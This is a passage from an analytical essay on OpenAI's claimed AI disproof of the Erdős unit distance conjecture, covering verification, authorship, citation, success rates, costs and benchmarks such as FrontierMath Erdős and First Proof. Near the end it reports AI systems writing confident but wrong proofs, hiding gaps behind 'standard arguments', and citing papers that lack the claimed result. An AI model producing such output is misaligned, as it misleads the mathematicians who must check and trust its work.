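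When OpenAI's staff rewrote the proof, they also added about ten pages to explain those three. They put the geometry before the number fields, reversing the model's order, and added definitions, references and a comparison with Erdős's grid.

Newport was writing within a day of the announcement, and one can see how he might have got this impression. A long transcript did exist. Latent Space (2026), a newsletter about AI, mentioned 125 pages of output and a "page 39 moment" that was attracting attention. Those pages are presumably the edited chain of thought that OpenAI released alongside the polished paper. A reader who saw only those two documents could easily suppose that people had extracted the paper's proof from the chain of thought. The model's own answer, which came between the two, appears a few pages into the paper.

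Alon and colleagues give the same order of events in a footnote. The model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then refined the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. "In one shot" means that the model produced the proof in a single response, without a conversation in which someone could have steered it. The phrase doesn't indicate how many such responses OpenAI had requested.

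Bloom writes in the same paper that the original proof was "completely valid". According to the footnote, however, phrases such as "AI proof" refer throughout to the file that people had already refined with Codex, so the nine mathematicians may strictly have been vouching for the edited version. Anyone can now compare that version with the original response. The construction and the main estimates are the same. One visible change is in the formula for how many primes to use, where the editors replaced a quantity that depends on the tower with a simpler lower bound for it. Both choices work. The footnote's claim that the refinement was expositional therefore seems fair.

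The nine could check the proof line by line, but they could not check in the same way how OpenAI had obtained it. Gowers describes the result as the first famous open problem that AI had solved "with no human intervention once it had been trained and then given the problem". He was not present at the run, so he must have relied on what OpenAI told him and on the documents it supplied. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch faces the same limit in *Two Erdos Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, where he asks whether the proof is AI-generated or merely AI-assisted. He thinks the question is hard and perhaps a matter of degree. He reads Marcus as saying "assisted" but chooses "generated" because he trusts Alon and colleagues, whose word is excellent evidence that the proof is correct but weaker evidence about what happened inside OpenAI.

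OpenAI's account is still credible. The company says in writing that its researchers began to study the solution only after the automated grading, so its account would be plainly false if someone had given the model a hint. OpenAI also published the prompt and the response. The weaker GPT-5.5 later disproved the conjecture with a hint of a few words, so a stronger model could plausibly have done it without one. Marcus and Newport offer no evidence of a hidden hint.

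### Checking, improving and explaining

OpenAI first sent the response to an AI grading pipeline, which rated the proof correct with high confidence. OpenAI says it did this after the model had finished, so the grading doesn't contradict the claim that no scaffold had guided the search. People at the company then examined the proof with some help from AI. According to Gasarch, the researcher Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified its answer.

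Sellke and Sawhney also asked Litt to check it, because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich construction. He soon convinced himself that the solution was correct. Victor Wang thinks the checking went smoothly partly because the digested proof is only a few pages long for a reader with a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. He suspects people would have been less willing to spend time on the details of a somewhat longer argument. Wood worries more generally that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one. A confident verdict from another AI would not have reassured her much, and OpenAI evidently didn't think it was enough either, since it went to outside experts before announcing anything.

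People made most of the early improvements to the proof. Sawin simplified the argument and says he then got his better exponent by making every step explicit and sharpening it. Bloom also credits OpenAI's human researchers, who had improved the proof before the outside mathematicians developed it further.

People did most of the explaining too. The model's response is hard to read, even for a mathematician. It doesn't mention Erdős's grid, and it doesn't explain why anyone would look for the answer in number fields. The edited paper compares the construction with the grid, and Alon and colleagues add the history, the earlier uses of similar methods and some reasons why experts had missed it. Bloom writes that people still play "a vital role" in digesting a proof and exploring its consequences. Gasarch expects that role to become a humble one, and writes that in future everyone will be a graduate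 student who verifies and cleans up what AI produces.

"Solved autonomously" is accurate if solving means finding a correct proof and writing it down. Gowers's wording is better than OpenAI's because it makes clear that the autonomy began after people had trained the model and given it the problem. Newport also warned against imagining AI systems as "standalone mathematicians", and that warning still applies after the correction of his story. In May the model did not choose its question, and other people had to establish that its answer was right and work out what it meant for geometry. Professional mathematicians do all of these things, though rarely all of them alone.

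### The name on the paper

*Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* lists "OpenAI" as its only author. In Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), Lance Fortnow reports that Sébastien Bubeck contacted the blog to object after Fortnow's co-blogger Gasarch named three of the people involved. Bubeck said the result was an achievement of the whole company, and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the funnel.

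Fortnow agreed with him in this case. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. But OpenAI had listed itself, not the model, as an author. Fortnow's closest comparison was the ATLAS Collaboration, whose paper on the Higgs boson lists the collaboration at the top and nearly three thousand people at the end. He thought that if OpenAI wanted to publish in a journal, it should list everyone who had worked on the model and name at least one person to take responsibility for the paper.

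It is a little awkward to say both that the model worked alone and that everyone who built it deserves the credit. The two claims are compatible if building the model is separate from solving the problem, but then it is not obvious why the builders should be authors. A supervisor who spends five years training a student does not normally claim authorship of the student's theorem. Fortnow argues that once a model is on general release it becomes a tool, and that an outsider who uses it to answer an open question should disclose its role but need not add the company as an author. On that view, OpenAI's claim to authorship depends on its not having released the model yet, although the model would have contributed the same to the proof either way.

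OpenAI took a firmer position in August, when it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, Harris quotes the company's statement that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of human intellectual work. OpenAI's staff had prepared the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. The Leiden Declaration, by contrast, reserves authorship for people, and one of its drafters complained privately to Harris that OpenAI was being "extremely political" in taking all the responsibility and none of the credit. Harris also pointed out that the Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes leading computer science journals, requires every author to be an identifiable human being and does not allow collective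 authorship. It would therefore reject both "OpenAI" and the name of a model as authors.

One of Harris's readers argued that credit for the good points of a publication should go to whoever will take the blame for the bad ones. OpenAI's statement meets that test only in part, because the company accepts blame for errors without naming anyone who would bear it. The statement is still more honest about who did what than a conventional list of human authors would have been. The May paper's disclosure is probably more useful to a reader than its author line, because it describes each step from the prompt to the outside review, which few papers by human authors do. But it doesn't name a person to contact about problems such as a missing reference.

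### What the proof took from earlier work

Alon and colleagues say in their abstract that the argument "relies crucially" on ideas from three groups of mathematicians. Each supplied a different part.

Golod and Shafarevich supplied the infinite tower of fields. The symmetries of such a tower form a group, which can be described by generators, from which all its members are built, and relations, which are equations the generators must satisfy. Relations restrict a group, so a group with many generators and few relations tends to be large. For groups of the kind that arise here, Golod and Shafarevich proved that a finite group with d generators must have more than d²/4 relations. If there are fewer, the group is infinite and the tower never ends. In the simplified proof, d is 5. The group starts with at most five relations, and requiring the prime 101 to split in every field adds a sixth. The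 tower is therefore infinite, because six is just under the limit of 5²/4 = 6.25.

The model had to make many primes split, and each one added three relations, so it started with a much larger d. Because the limit on relations grows with the square of d, it could use about d²/100 primes, which add only 3d²/100 relations.

A relation can also make a generator redundant, which lowers the limit. Farshid Hajir and Christian Maire, later joined by Ravi Ramakrishna, had prevented this by choosing the primes so that the new relations involve only elements that are never needed as generators. The number of relations then goes up while d stays the same. The three had built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, which is more than the model needed. Alon and colleagues describe the model's version as a weaker form of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's argument.

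The third debt is to Ellenberg and Venkatesh, for the pigeonhole step that turns combinations of split primes into actual numbers. They had used it to study the class group, which measures how far a number field is from having unique factorisation. Alon and colleagues also trace the idea to Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan. The unit distance proof has the same outline, but it needs an enormous supply of numbers and almost any fixed denominator will do, whereas Ellenberg and Venkatesh needed only one number and the size of its denominator mattered.

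The model's remaining claim to credit is that it combined the ideas. Alon and colleagues find the novelty in letting the degree of the field go to infinity, and in the two lemmas that connect the number theory to points in a plane. They write that the ideas may be attributed to earlier authors "at least in retrospect", which is a judgement about who had them first and leaves open what the model drew on.

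### Wood's argument about citation

Wood thinks that the model's paper did not properly reference this earlier work. Her reasons for calling that a new kind of problem run roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians are obliged to cite earlier work whose ideas influenced their own.
2. When a human author leaves out closely related work, readers therefore assume that the author didn't know it and had the ideas independently.
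3. The model's paper leaves out closely related work.
4. The model is "in some sense" familiar with all the earlier work, because of its training.
5. So readers cannot make the usual assumption, and the omission may give the model credit for ideas that it took from other people.

Wood doesn't state the last step in those words. She asks mathematicians to agree on what proper citation would be, and she doesn't accuse anyone of plagiarism.

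The third premise is only partly true of the paper that OpenAI released. The model's own response has no reference list. It names Golod, Shafarevich and a few other standard sources in passing, but never mentions Hajir, Maire, Ramakrishna, Ellenberg or Venkatesh. OpenAI's staff added references, and a remark in their edited paper describes the construction of the fields as a special case of Hajir and Maire's method and attributes the way of forcing primes to split to Hajir and Maire's later paper with Ramakrishna. Wood may have been commenting on an earlier draft. Fortnow thought that OpenAI's paper had "a healthy references section", and the list is long, but it still omits Ellenberg and Venkatesh, one of the three sources that specialists consider crucial. Sawin cites them in the paper he wrote shortly afterwards.

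The fourth premise needs more care, and Wood's "in some sense" shows that she knew it. A model trained on a paper may retain nothing from it, or may retain a technique but not its source. A mathematician can likewise pick up a trick in a seminar and use it ten years later, believing that everybody knows it. There is some evidence that Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna influenced the model, since Wang writes that the chain of thought "likely indicates" that it used their work. Alon and colleagues point only to a resemblance to Ellenberg and Venkatesh's work, and the model could have arrived at a pigeonhole argument by itself.

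Her conclusion doesn't really depend on whether a particular paper influenced the proof, however. The usual excuse for a missing citation, that nobody can read everything, is weak for a company whose product has absorbed much of the mathematical literature and can search the rest. The model also didn't present the tower as its own. It called the argument standard in its first line but didn't say whose it was, so the people who published the result had a duty to find out.

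Wood's complaint is that an author should credit the people who made the tools, as a human who recombines them has to. She doesn't object to recombining them, and calls the argument "a beautiful application of number theory". A common reply to complaints like hers is that human mathematicians recombine known tools all the time. Gasarch says the line between combining known ideas and having new ones is very thin, but he is talking about originality rather than credit. If anything, the reply supports her complaint, because the more a proof depends on combining other people's ideas, the more its readers need to know whose they were.

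A better answer is that the companion paper supplied the missing references. It came out with the announcement, OpenAI linked to it, and its authors discuss all three debts and much related work on codes and sphere packings. Nobody who read both papers would be misled about where the tools came from. Referees often supply missing references for human authors too, and few people consider that scandalous.

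The remedy depended, though, on nine experts willing to read one proof closely before its release, and OpenAI soon produced more results. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported objections to the company's next ten results. A comment on Silicon Reckoner alleged an "abusive failure to cite a relevant reference" in the first of them. Each of these accusations would need checking against the papers, but they suggest that the problem Wood saw in May had not gone away. By October there were papers on 372 problems, far more than nine people could annotate.

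Wood also expects mathematicians to write many papers containing ideas that an AI suggested, and the profession has no settled way of acknowledging them. The companion paper has a very small example, in which its authors thank ChatGPT for finding a convenient reference for a published bound they needed on the size of the class group. That help is easy to acknowledge, but it would be much harder if ChatGPT had suggested a lemma whose idea came from a paper that neither it nor the authors could name.

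### Wang's question about published work

Wang asks about the "implicit social contract" between mathematicians and AI companies. He wonders whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, when they wrote what he calls their beautiful papers, had in mind that an AI might use them to produce headline results, possibly with large financial consequences. He also asks whether all mathematicians who make their work freely available online want it to be freely available to AI as well. He leaves both questions open, and better citation would not resolve them.

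The point about recombination is stronger here than it was against Wood. Mathematicians publish theorems so that other people can use them, and they have never had a right to approve the use. Companies have long built encryption products on published number theory, usually without paying the number theorists. Fortnow would not list the mathematicians whose work went into the training data as authors, even if one could identify them all, because by convention a paper cites the work it relies on and does not list the people who did that work as coauthors.

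The convention of crediting earlier work with a citation developed among mathematicians in roughly the same position. A mathematician who uses a colleague's theorem publishes the result, and the colleague can use it in turn. OpenAI followed part of this practice in May when it published the proof for free, and Sawin and others were building on it within days. But it did not share the model, so nobody outside the company could use it to try the next problem. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna received a citation in a remark, as they would have from a human author. Whether that is enough depends on what mathematicians thought they were agreeing to when they put their papers online, and most did so before anyone had reason to consider the question.

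## Missing information about failures and costs

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many responses the company had requested by the time its model produced the unit distance proof, or how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Marcus complained that this leaves a numerator (one famous problem solved) without a denominator (the number of problems and attempts, including failures).

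### What a single success can show

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a certain problem on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts, that chance rises to 95%. A company that made 300 attempts and published the one that worked could truthfully say that its model had solved the problem in one shot. Another company, whose model succeeds half the time, could publish the same proof and make the same claim. A mathematician deciding whether to give one of these models a problem of her own would very much like to know its success rate.

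A checked proof is just as valid, and matters just as much to geometry, however many failed attempts went unreported. In drug trials, unreported failures can affect whether a result should be believed. If twenty teams test a useless drug at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them gets a good result by luck, and publishing only that result misleads people about the drug. In the case of the proof, the number of failures matters when someone uses the proof to judge the model, for instance to predict how it will do on the next problem and what that will cost.

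Outsiders learn less from one success by a model than from one by a mathematician. A mathematician has time for only a few problems, which limits how many failures there can be for each theorem, while a company can run copies of a model on hundreds of problems at once. This difference is a response to the possible objection that nobody asks mathematicians to publish their failures. Tsimerman did describe his failed attempt on this problem, but only after the model had succeeded.

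In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Wood complains that AI falsely claims to have proofs. Her complaint resembles Marcus's, but it requires counting how many of the claimed proofs were correct rather than how many attempts succeeded. For example, two models might each solve one problem in a hundred. The first reports failure on the other 99, while the second produces confidently written but wrong proofs, and somebody has to find the mistake in each. Only the first model is much use to a mathematician, even though both have the same success rate.

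Checking can be slow even for experts. In the OpenAI Podcast episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, the researchers who ran the model recall that their colleague Mehtaab Sawhney at first called the unit distance proof definitely wrong, then later gave it a 50% chance of being right. Tao reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, that sites such as the Erdős problems catalogue hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. A substantial number of these can't yet be counted as successes or failures, because no expert has volunteered to vouch for them and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to.

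### What OpenAI disclosed

Hongxun Wu, one of the researchers, said on the podcast that OpenAI had tested the model on a selected subset of the Erdős problems to find the upper limit of what it could do. He did not say how many problems the subset contained. The catalogue still listed 652 open problems in August, so if unit distance was the model's only success, its success rate could have been anywhere from one in a few to one in several hundred, a range too wide to be of much use.

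The company has published fuller accounts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* describes how it ran an internal model on all ten problems in the first round of First Proof, an earlier test, and shared the model's proof attempts. Two days after the unit distance announcement, Google also reported that its AlphaProof Nexus system had resolved nine of the 353 Erdős statements it tried.

OpenAI was more open about how often its models could solve the unit distance problem itself. After verifying the proof, it ran them on the problem again with varying amounts of test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question, and plotted the success rate. According to the podcast, the rate reaches about 50% when the model uses a lot of this compute. Understanding AI interpreted the same plot less favorably, as showing that the model succeeds only half the time even with the most compute,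 and added that OpenAI might have run the problem many times before getting a solution.

That is possible, but the plot makes it less likely. OpenAI collected these results after the first success, and a one-in-a-hundred fluke would not have recurred in half of the later attempts. At 50% per attempt, four attempts give a 94% chance of at least one proof. If the model had similar time in the original test, OpenAI probably didn't need hundreds of attempts. The researchers also say they were testing two internal models and saw correct solutions from both, although the announcement credits the proof to one.

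Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, found that OpenAI's success rate rises faster with extra computation than it would if the computation only allowed more independent attempts, as in the 1% example. Rybin concluded that thinking for longer helped more than starting again from scratch. This may be because a model can use information from one failed construction in the next. The finding counts somewhat against the view that the computer just tries many things until it gets lucky.

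The plot covers only one problem, however, and OpenAI chose it because the model had already solved it. The model could succeed 50% of the time on that problem and almost never on the rest of the collection. Rybin estimated that GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's best public model at the time, could solve 0.4% of minor open problems in one attempt. He asked whether this meant that the model would solve a few problems in a thousand fairly reliably and the rest never, or that it had a tiny chance on every problem. He thought the first was mostly right but wanted more experiments. The difference matters to anyone paying for attempts, because repeating them helps a great deal in the second case and hardly at all in the first.

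### Whether an older model could have done it

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel reads OpenAI's announcement as an implicit claim that the new model is a step up from its predecessors and close to automating mathematics. He argues that to support this claim scientifically, OpenAI would have to show that the earlier models couldn't find the same construction. But Xiao Ma had already got it from GPT-5.5 Pro, which anyone could pay to use.

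Hoel read the whole exchange and thought the hints were minimal. Ma told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and asked it to expand on one of them. Hoel thinks a simple program could give the same prompts. If so, the May result might come from extensive searching, better prompting, or something unusually easy about this problem. On the most sceptical view, he says, we know for sure only that the new model can solve the problem without being told that an answer exists. He compares the hint to the magic feather in *Dumbo*, which the elephant turns out not to need.

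The hints probably helped more than he allows. Telling the model that someone had disproved the conjecture gave it the first of Gowers's hints, to look for a counterexample, which most specialists had lacked for eighty years. Ma was also working after OpenAI had published the answer, so he was well placed to recognise a promising idea. A program that tried Hoel's recipe on every open problem would have to follow up every idea, and on most problems it would start by telling the model something false. It would also produce many more wrong proofs for somebody to check.

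In its replies, OpenAI has conceded part of his point. Noam Brown, who leads the company's reasoning team, answered that the new model makes discoveries of this kind easier. On the podcast, Brown's colleagues said the later reproductions had needed more structure or steering, but it wasn't surprising if other methods also reached the result, given how much test-time compute helps. If more computation can substitute for a better model, one theorem isn't enough to establish which of the two was responsible.

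Hoel's argument makes the proof weaker evidence of the unreleased model's ability, but it also implies that the models people already had were more capable than they seemed. A public model needed only a few more words of prompting to disprove a famous conjecture, and apparently nobody had noticed. The same thing happened after OpenAI announced ten further results in August. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's report that two released models, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, had since proved the existence of non-sofic groups in their ordinary chat windows. Mowshowitz concluded that there had been an "overhang" of proofs within reach of existing models. Hoel had asked in May why many more problems weren't being solved if the models were so close, and by October many more were. He was still right to ask for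 controls, because without them nobody could tell how many of those solutions came from better models and how many from people finally asking.

### Tao's list of shortcomings

Tao was already making the general complaint before OpenAI's announcement. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quoted him on "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In his more detailed Congress lecture, he writes the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template, with blanks for the AI tools, the expense, the human supervision, the research tasks and the success rate. People who argue about whether AI "can do mathematics" have often filled in the blanks differently. They also tend, he says, to confuse whether such a claim is true with whether they would like it to be.

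Tao thinks that most of the public evidence for filling in the blanks doesn't come from controlled conditions. He names several faults, and the unit distance result has some of them more than others:

- **Reporting bias.** Companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. OpenAI didn't say how the model did on the rest of its collection.
- **Attempts.** The success-rate plot helps here, though it describes later runs and not the original test.
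- **Human scaffolding.** OpenAI did well on this, since it published the prompt and the response. The podcast adds that the model could browse the web and run Python, as in an ordinary ChatGPT session. The first thing it looked up was the word "unit" in the Cambridge Dictionary.
- **Compute.** OpenAI put no price on the run.
- **Contamination**, or how much of the answer was already in the literature. Nobody had published a disproof for the model to copy, but most of the tools were there.

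Adamczewski and Bloom adopted this list when they designed their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős. They described announced solutions in nearly Marcus's words, as a numerator without a denominator. They also objected, as Hoel did, that nobody systematically gives different models the same problems.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom had previously criticised people for using his catalogue to measure AI progress, because its problems range from famous conjectures to questions that hardly anyone had tried. For the benchmark he picked 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, each of which would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. He admits that the selection reflects his taste, and seven of the problems concern one of his favourite subjects, Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which every pair has a different sum). He estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five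 Erdős problems of this calibre, including unit distance. If one adds those to the 68, AI had solved roughly 4% to 7% of the best problems by August. The estimate is imprecise because Bloom judged some problems before their solution and others after it, but it uses a better denominator than any OpenAI provided in May.

A model passes by proving or disproving a conjecture in Lean. A separate program then rechecks the proof and confirms that the model hasn't changed the statement or added an assumption, so Wood's worry about persuasive but wrong proofs doesn't apply. The models work without internet access or human help, but they have an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Each gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

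Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 conjectures. It solved two (3%), one with a counterexample and the other with a proof, at costs of $218 and $247. The other models were OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its update, 5.1.

OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom calculated its costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Every Astra attempt therefore had nearly twice the intended budget. They corrected for this by leaving out a third success, a disproof that cost $405 at Astra's actual prices.

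They also gave Astra many further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved five conjectures in all. These extra attempts fall outside the benchmark's rules, but they show how reliably the model could repeat each success:

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers with distinct sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
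| 74: infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: prime factors of sums | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside graphs with many edges | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: possible growth rates in graph theory | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is probably the oldest open question Erdős left. It dates from 1931, when he was 18, and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2^n as one likes.

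The table partly answers Rybin's question. Astra solved two of the conjectures every time it tried. On 56 of the 63 it never solved, it made between two and five complete attempts each, 172 in total. With a 2% chance of success on each attempt, it would have had about a 3% chance of failing all 172. Its ability therefore seems to be concentrated in a few problems, with very little on the others at these budgets. Problems 548 and 571 fall in between. The 1% example therefore describes this model poorly, though it does show how a denominator can mislead.

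The benchmark also includes the sort of control that Hoel wanted. Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the older models solved none. That difference is small, but Astra succeeded in all ten attempts on problems 74 and 126, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The older models had only one attempt each, and some may have found an argument that they couldn't write out in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that scores may substantially understate mathematical ability because a model sometimes has to rebuild standard theorems that Lean's library lacks. The comparison also doesn't answer Hoel's question about unit distance, since that conjecture was no longer open and so wasn't in the test.

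### What a solution costs

Newport, writing in Marcus's post, guessed that the unit distance model was "massively expensive to prompt", and expected smaller models with better scaffolding to prevail. Rybin estimated the cost from OpenAI's edited chain of thought, which runs to about 120 pages. He assumed that the original was twenty times as long, or one to two million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The proof would then have cost at most $100 at the highest raw running cost he knew of, and $540 at GPT-5.5 Pro's retail price.

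The factor of twenty is a guess, and a factor of a hundred would multiply both figures by five. But the successes in FrontierMath Erdős cost between $47 and $1,384 each, so Rybin's estimate is believable. Newport was probably wrong if he meant that a single successful run costs a fortune.

Failed attempts accounted for most of the cost. Adamczewski and Bloom spent roughly $20,000 on Astra's benchmark run, or about $10,000 for each conjecture it solved. With the extra attempts, the total passed $220,000, or $44,000 for each of the five solved conjectures. The fourteen successful attempts made up only about $4,600, or 2%, of that total. If Adamczewski and Bloom had published only the five solutions and the price of the cheapest successful run for each, they could have accurately said that the solutions cost less than $1,600.

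In August, OpenAI presented ten results and wrote that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices. It called the ten "a selection" and did not say how many problems the model had failed to solve. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI releases on his blog, took the $2,000 as the price of each result, although OpenAI's wording describes a total. He also remarked that OpenAI had not said how many problems had used up the same money without a solution. If successful runs also made up 2% of OpenAI's spending, the total cost was closer to $100,000. Nobody outside the company can check that, and the share may have been quite different because OpenAI chose its own problems.

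Even the larger amounts are small compared with the salaries of the people who had worked on these problems for decades. Adamczewski and Bloom say that $10,000 may be a modest price for resolving an important open problem. In his remarks on the unit distance proof, Gowers worried that solving lots of problems this way might be too expensive, "not to mention environmentally unfriendly", unless small models could soon do what large ones did. Money seems to be less of an obstacle than he feared, at least for a funder who can tolerate many failures.

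### The October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger, with papers on 372 open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe it on their benchmark's website as a release of over 700 proofs. Both numbers count successes and leave out failed attempts, so readers can't tell from them whether the models' success rate was 90% or 5%.

Bloom's list supplies part of the missing information. He fixed his 68 conjectures in August, before anyone knew which would be solved, so outsiders can calculate the fraction solved whether or not OpenAI reports its failures. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in the October release. The 17 also include solutions from Adamczewski and Bloom's own attempts, so OpenAI solved at most 25% of the list. If the company didn't try all 68, its success rate on those it tried is higher than its share of the list.

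That is a large jump from the 3% that Astra had scored under controlled conditions, and outsiders can't easily explain it. OpenAI may have used a better model, spent far more than $300 on each problem, or made many attempts and kept the best. What a mathematician with an ordinary subscription could expect depends on which of these happened, and all of them are on Tao's list. Still, someone who read Marcus's objection in May as a hint that the successes were rare flukes would have expected far fewer than 17.

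### First Proof's second round

First Proof takes another approach to contamination. Its organisers use problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but never published or put online. The answers and their difficulty are therefore known, and no model can have memorised the answers. In the first round, in February 2026, participants ran their own systems and the organisers graded nothing. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every test themselves in the second round, which they report in *First Proof Second Batch*. They accepted ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that university teams had built on public models, gave each ten problems, and allowed no further interaction.

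This produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because of a technical fault. Thirty specialists refereed them much as they would for a journal, but without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning repairs so routine that the referee wouldn't need to see them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. According to Tao, computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

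The "seven out of ten" counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems solved it. A user normally has one system, and *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best one scored six. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts the best system's score at six or seven. Castelvecchi's headline also needs some care, because the people who supplied the problems had all solved them beforehand, so humans were bound to get ten out of ten, however long they had taken. One problem's contributors had worked on it for four or five months.

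The organisers had also screened the problems by giving several slightly weaker models up to thirty minutes on each candidate. None of these models solved any of the ten problems used in the test. The set is therefore harder for AI than a random sample of research questions would be, which makes the passing rate more impressive.

Abouzaid and colleagues are most useful on Wood's question because they describe what the wrong answers looked like. The systems tended to write out the routine parts of an argument in great detail but give little detail for the hardest step, sometimes stating that it followed from "standard arguments". Some cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. The mistakes were therefore often where a tired reader would be most likely to miss them. A proof could also pass despite poor scholarship, because referees could not mark a correct proof below "minor revisions"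 for bad citations. Several solutions to a problem about Möbius bands reused the terminology, and even the labels, of an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, without citing him.

In one of the best results, a system solved a problem about random processes by a route that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. But no system made substantial progress on a metric geometry problem from Larry Guth, one of the two mathematicians who had nearly solved Erdős's distinct distances problem. Guth had needed about two weeks to solve it as a young researcher, spending a third of his time on it.

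The success rates of seven out of ten in First Proof and two out of 68 for GPT-6 Astra on Bloom's problems differ mostly because of the problems, even though Astra is newer than any system in First Proof. First Proof's problems had known solutions of at most eight pages, which their authors had typically found in days, weeks or months, whereas specialists had failed on many of Bloom's for decades. Referees could also accept a proof with small gaps, which Lean would reject. A success rate therefore means little without a description of the problems. If OpenAI had told Marcus in May that it had succeeded on, say, one problem in fifty, he would still have needed to see the other 49 to judge how impressive that was.

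## What "general-purpose" does and does not imply

OpenAI called the model behind the unit distance proof "general-purpose". The word can mean that a company built a model for all sorts of tasks, without special training or software for mathematics. It can also mean that the model is good at many different things. A good proof from a model designed for many tasks does not show that the model is good at the other tasks.

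OpenAI states the claim about design outright but argues for wide ability only conditionally. It writes that if a model can do what this proof required and produce work that survives expert scrutiny, then its abilities are also useful in fields such as biology, physics, engineering and medicine. Newport accepts the claim about design, which he thinks is the real technical news, but rejects the inference from mathematics to other fields.

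### How the model was made

OpenAI says that it did not train the model "specifically for mathematics", but mathematics could still have had a special place in the training. A week before the announcement, Newport (2026), in his podcast episode *Is AI About to “Eat Everything”?*, described how companies have improved their models since late 2024. They take a model that has already learnt from a vast amount of text and tune it on questions with known answers, in subjects where such questions are plentiful. Mathematics is an obvious candidate, so a general-purpose model may still have been tuned on a great deal of it. OpenAI hasn't said how much mathematics this model's training included. Scientific American also describes the model as trained for general reasoning, presumably on OpenAI's word.

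The claim about scaffolding is also narrow, since the model had a web browser and Python. OpenAI rules out only a scaffold for searching through proof strategies, meaning a program that controls which approaches the model tries and which it drops.

In the email that Marcus published, Newport writes that people had for some years combined language models with older mathematical software to explore techniques too tedious for most mathematicians. Most of those systems needed intricate scaffolding, while OpenAI's model did the same sort of work by writing out its reasoning. But Newport assumed that so large a model would be expensive to run, so he predicted that AI-assisted mathematics would turn to smaller, cheaper models, tuned for mathematics and combined with more powerful scaffolds.

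The forecast has separate parts about the model's size, its training and the software around it. Each could turn out right or wrong independently of the others.

### AlphaProof Nexus

A week after the announcement, Newport devoted another episode to it. According to Summify's *Did AI Just “Solve” Math?*, a machine-generated summary of that episode, he presented Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus as a better way to do mathematics with AI than prompting one very large model.

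The system starts from a problem stated in Lean, with a gap where the proof should go. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes four versions of the software that tries to fill the gap:

- Agent A runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, independently of one another. Each copy writes proof steps, Lean's compiler checks them, and any error messages go into the next attempt.
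- Agent B can also send a missing piece of a proof to AlphaProof, which Google trained by reinforcement learning on olympiad mathematics.
- Agent C makes the copies share a pool of unfinished proofs. A lighter model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, judges how plausible and novel each one is and ranks them with the Elo system used for chess players.
- Agent D combines all of this.

Agent D is the version that settled nine of the 353 Erdős statements, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

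The 353 statements were the ones people had already written in Lean. They included variants and separate parts of the same problem, so "nine Erdős problems" is an overstatement. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in a footnote that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which Nexus unambiguously resolved four. For one of these four, problem 26, it disproved a weaker variant, which is a stronger result than the question required. Erdős did not say which kind of density he meant in problem 741, so the problem has three readings, and Nexus settled two. It also settled two of the three parts of problem 12. For problem 138, it resolved only a variant, which Erdős had also posed. The main question stayed open, and Bloom later put it on his list of 68.

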